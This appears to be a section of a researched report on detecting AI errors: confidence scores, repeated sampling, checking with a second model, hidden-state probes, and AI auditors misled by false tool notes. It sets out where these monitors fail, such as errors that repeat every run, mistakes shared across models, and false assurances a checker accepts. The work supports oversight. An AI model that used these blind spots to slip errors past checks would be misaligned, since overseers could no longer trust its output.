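The 95% interval for the first classifier (0.525 to 0.571) lies entirely above 0.5, so the auditors go slightly too far in describing these results as statistically indistinguishable from chance. Their test does show that the signal is weaker than 0.60, the minimum they had chosen for practical use. Gemma's score of 0.54 was marginally lower than that of Apple's model, although the auditors state that the errors of Apple's model are harder to detect than those of the other three.

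Only 858 of the 3,019 answers (28%) were right. The model hardly counts as partly reliable on these questions, and users who noticed this would have good reason to doubt every answer. The high share of errors doesn't by itself lower the AUROC, which compares wrong answers with right ones regardless of how many there are of each. But a model that is usually right may make different kinds of errors, and this test can't show whether those would be as hard to spot.

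No human readers took part, and the features did not capture the meaning of the answers. A reader who knows the subject can reject a wrong date even if the model states it confidently. The result is therefore worrying mainly for people who don't already know the answer, who are also the most likely to ask.

The model's stated confidence did not help flag wrong answers. On factual questions, it averaged 99 out of 100 and had an AUROC of 0.47, where 0.5 is chance. Scoring that rewards guessing may be one reason for such overconfidence, as Kalai and colleagues argue. Answer length did no better than chance on trivia but had an AUROC of 0.68 on grade-school mathematics, perhaps because the model writes more when a problem is hard.

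### Asking the same question several times

A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. In repeated sampling, the model answers the same question several times, choosing its words with some randomness, and a program withholds the answer if the results disagree too much. The two-answer remedy that Kalai and colleagues tested works similarly, but repeated sampling usually involves more runs. With five runs, agreement had an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on mathematics, well above the best result Pandey and colleagues got from a single answer.

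They then tried the method on 76 false-premise questions. The number that the model answered confidently fell from 57 (75%) to two (2.6%). No direct answer to these questions could be right, so a program that withheld every answer would have scored even better.

Their results on 103 ordinary factual questions give a better idea of the cost. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

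| 103 factual questions | One run | Five runs, withholding when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers shown | 44 | 24 |
| Wrong answers shown | 59 | 5 |
| Answers withheld | 0 | 74 |
| Share of shown answers that were right | 43% | 83% |
| Total runs | 103 | 515 |

The program caught 54 of the 59 wrong answers, a catch rate of 92%. It also withheld 20 of the 44 right ones, a false-alarm rate of 45%, and left users with an answer to 28% of their questions. Each right answer took about 21 runs, up from 2.3, which slows replies and drains the battery faster on a phone. A developer can show more answers by accepting weaker agreement, or use the extra runs only for questions where a mistake would be serious.

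### Errors that change and errors that repeat

Repeated sampling can't catch an error that the model makes every time. Suppose that a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability r on each run, and the program shows an answer only if all five runs agree. The wrong answer then gets through with probability

r⁵.

That is 3% if r is 50%, 59% if r is 90%, and 95% if r is 99%. Doubling the runs to ten would only lower the last figure to 90%.

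Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, separate random errors from systematic ones with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers define "error incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is zero if a model always fails in the same way and one if its failures are entirely random.

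For example, on a question with three options, a model might choose the right one in 40% of runs and each wrong one in 30%. If the right answer is written as (1, 0, 0), the average answer is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and bias² is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.54. The average squared distance between a single run and the average answer is 0.66. The total error is the sum of the two, 1.20, and incoherence is 0.66/1.20, or 55%. A second model that always chose the same wrong option would have an error of 2 and an incoherence of zero.

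Averaging several runs divides the variance by the number of runs but doesn't change the bias. With five runs, the first model's error falls from 1.20 to about 0.67, while the second model's stays at 2. Hägele and colleagues saw this pattern when they averaged OpenAI's o4-mini's answers to difficult science questions.

The researchers tested several reasoning models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, on exam questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error was random. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed level or rose as model size increased, though that trend was noisy.

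Repeated sampling should therefore work best on long, hard jobs and worst on easy questions put to a strong model, which are also the ones people are least likely to check. But long jobs are often impossible to repeat because, as Hägele and colleagues point out, an agent's actions may be irreversible. For example, an agent can't take back an email it has sent.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied repeated errors. They counted an error as repeated if the model gave the same wrong answer, perhaps in different words, in its default reply and in 15 further runs. In larger Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between runs were much rarer, but repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common.

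They then tested semantic entropy, which groups a model's answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied. On repeated errors it was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is barely better than chance at best and at worst means the method tended to rate wrong answers as more reliable than correct ones.

Earlier sections gave reasons why people might catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves. The same can happen with automatic checks, even if nobody becomes complacent. A larger model can have both a lower error rate, p, and a lower catch rate, q, under repeated sampling. Tan and colleagues used short questions and models with at most 72 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far this applies to the best current models.

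### Asking a different model

When a model repeats its own mistakes, a different model may not make the same ones. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, tested this in October with models that find things on a screen, as an agent must before it clicks. Each model received screenshots and instructions, 260 in all, and had to point to the right place. When a model pointed to the wrong place, a second call to the same model pointed to almost the same spot in 64% to 83% of cases. A different model did so in 29% to 48%.

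A program can flag a task whenever two answers are too far apart, which gives the catch rates below.

| Model | Error rate | Errors caught by a second call | Errors caught by another model | Tasks flagged by a second call | Tasks flagged by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 9% | 17% | 61% | 4% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17% | 36% | 71% | 9% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.8 | 27% | 27% | 52% | 10% | 22% |

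The other model caught more errors partly because it raised more flags. For GPT-6.1, it flagged about 37 tasks, of which 14 were errors. A second call flagged about 11, of which four were errors. With either method, a flag was right a little over a third of the time. These figures are rough because there were only 23 errors to catch, but the other two models showed the same advantage.

Gemini 3.8 checked GPT-6.1, though on its own it made three times as many errors as GPT-6.1. A checker can evidently be much weaker than the model it checks, as long as it makes different mistakes.

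Disagreement shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. On 600 further tasks, a simple vote among three models missed 12.3% of the targets, only slightly fewer than the 12.7% missed by a vote among three runs of GPT-6.1. The miss rate fell to 9.3% only when a model also scored and compared the candidate points.

Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right, either. Shi and colleagues prove a general version of this. For example, if no model ever notices a certain small icon, the models' reports will be identical whether or not it is on the screen, so no rule based only on the reports can distinguish a complete list of what is on the screen from one that omits the icon.

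The rate at which different models share mistakes varies widely. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one Qwen model's repeated errors were also repeated errors for a larger Llama model. But on the multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

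These results are compatible because the 87% covers only models that had already failed, and a multiple-choice question has few wrong answers to choose from. Still, other evidence also points to shared mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters.

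*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. A checker from another company is therefore safer, but even that may help less as models improve.

### Reading a model's internal states

While a model produces an answer, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, on the hidden states from answers known to be right or wrong. The probe then scores each new answer using only one run of the model.

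Hallucination can be detected from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes at each layer, at least in small models. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found the signal strongest in the middle and later layers. A simple weighted sum of these numbers detected it about as well as a more complex probe.

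What the signal represents is less clear. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether it is true. If so, a probe would catch invented answers but miss false beliefs that the model recalls in the same way as facts. Tan and colleagues' results fit this account. When they trained and tested their probes on the same set of questions, the probes had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied between runs and 0.75 to 0.86 on repeated errors.

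That is still far better than the results from semantic entropy on repeated errors. Tan and colleagues also gave the answer to a second model, read that model's hidden states, and combined the two scores. This raised the range for repeated errors to 0.81–0.93, so a second model can help even without writing its own answer.

A developer also needs to know how much a probe adds to signals that don't require hidden states. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong detector from the question, the text of the answer, the model's word probabilities and the agreement between runs. Adding hidden states raised its AUROC by about 0.004 when models had to recall the catalogue numbers of security weaknesses and attack techniques, and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

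The 0.004 improvement understates how well probes work, because a detector that looked only at the catalogue number already scored 0.98 for one of the two models, leaving almost no room for improvement. The 0.039 improvement is a fairer measure, though still modest. Probes also need access to a model's internals, which Apple doesn't give developers, so an app built on Apple's model would have to rely on repeated runs or a second model.

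### AI checkers that trust a tool's assurance

An AI checker can also examine the work itself, although the judge of customer-service conversations described earlier passed nearly everything. Developers often give such a checker the findings of other tools. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied what happens when those findings are false. They had 11 model set-ups look for security flaws in short pieces of code, with notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes falsely stated that a necessary safety check was present or that one was missing.

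False assurances did more harm than false alarms. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true and 64% when they contained a false assurance about the same operations. The largest drop for any model was 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it, because the model looked at the line in question and found the check that was supposedly missing.

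In the audits, Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could recognize false assurances but had mostly not checked them during the audits. When verifying claims separately, it also wrongly rejected 45% of the true warnings. Not every model disputed false alarms more often than false assurances, and one did the opposite.

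Adding a second automatic check after a first is likely to help less than their separate catch rates suggest. If the first tool misses an error and reports that the code is safe, that false note makes the second checker more likely to miss the error too. Multiplying the two miss rates, as if the checks were independent, would therefore underestimate how many errors get past both. Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, so the size of the effect could differ with a real tool's mistakes.

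Rewording the notes didn't reliably help. Presenting each assurance as a claim to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on a new set, and the smaller gain could be chance. Using a separate call to check every claim against the code, then showing the auditing model which claims the code contradicted, worked better. This raised detection on new functions from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could also be chance.
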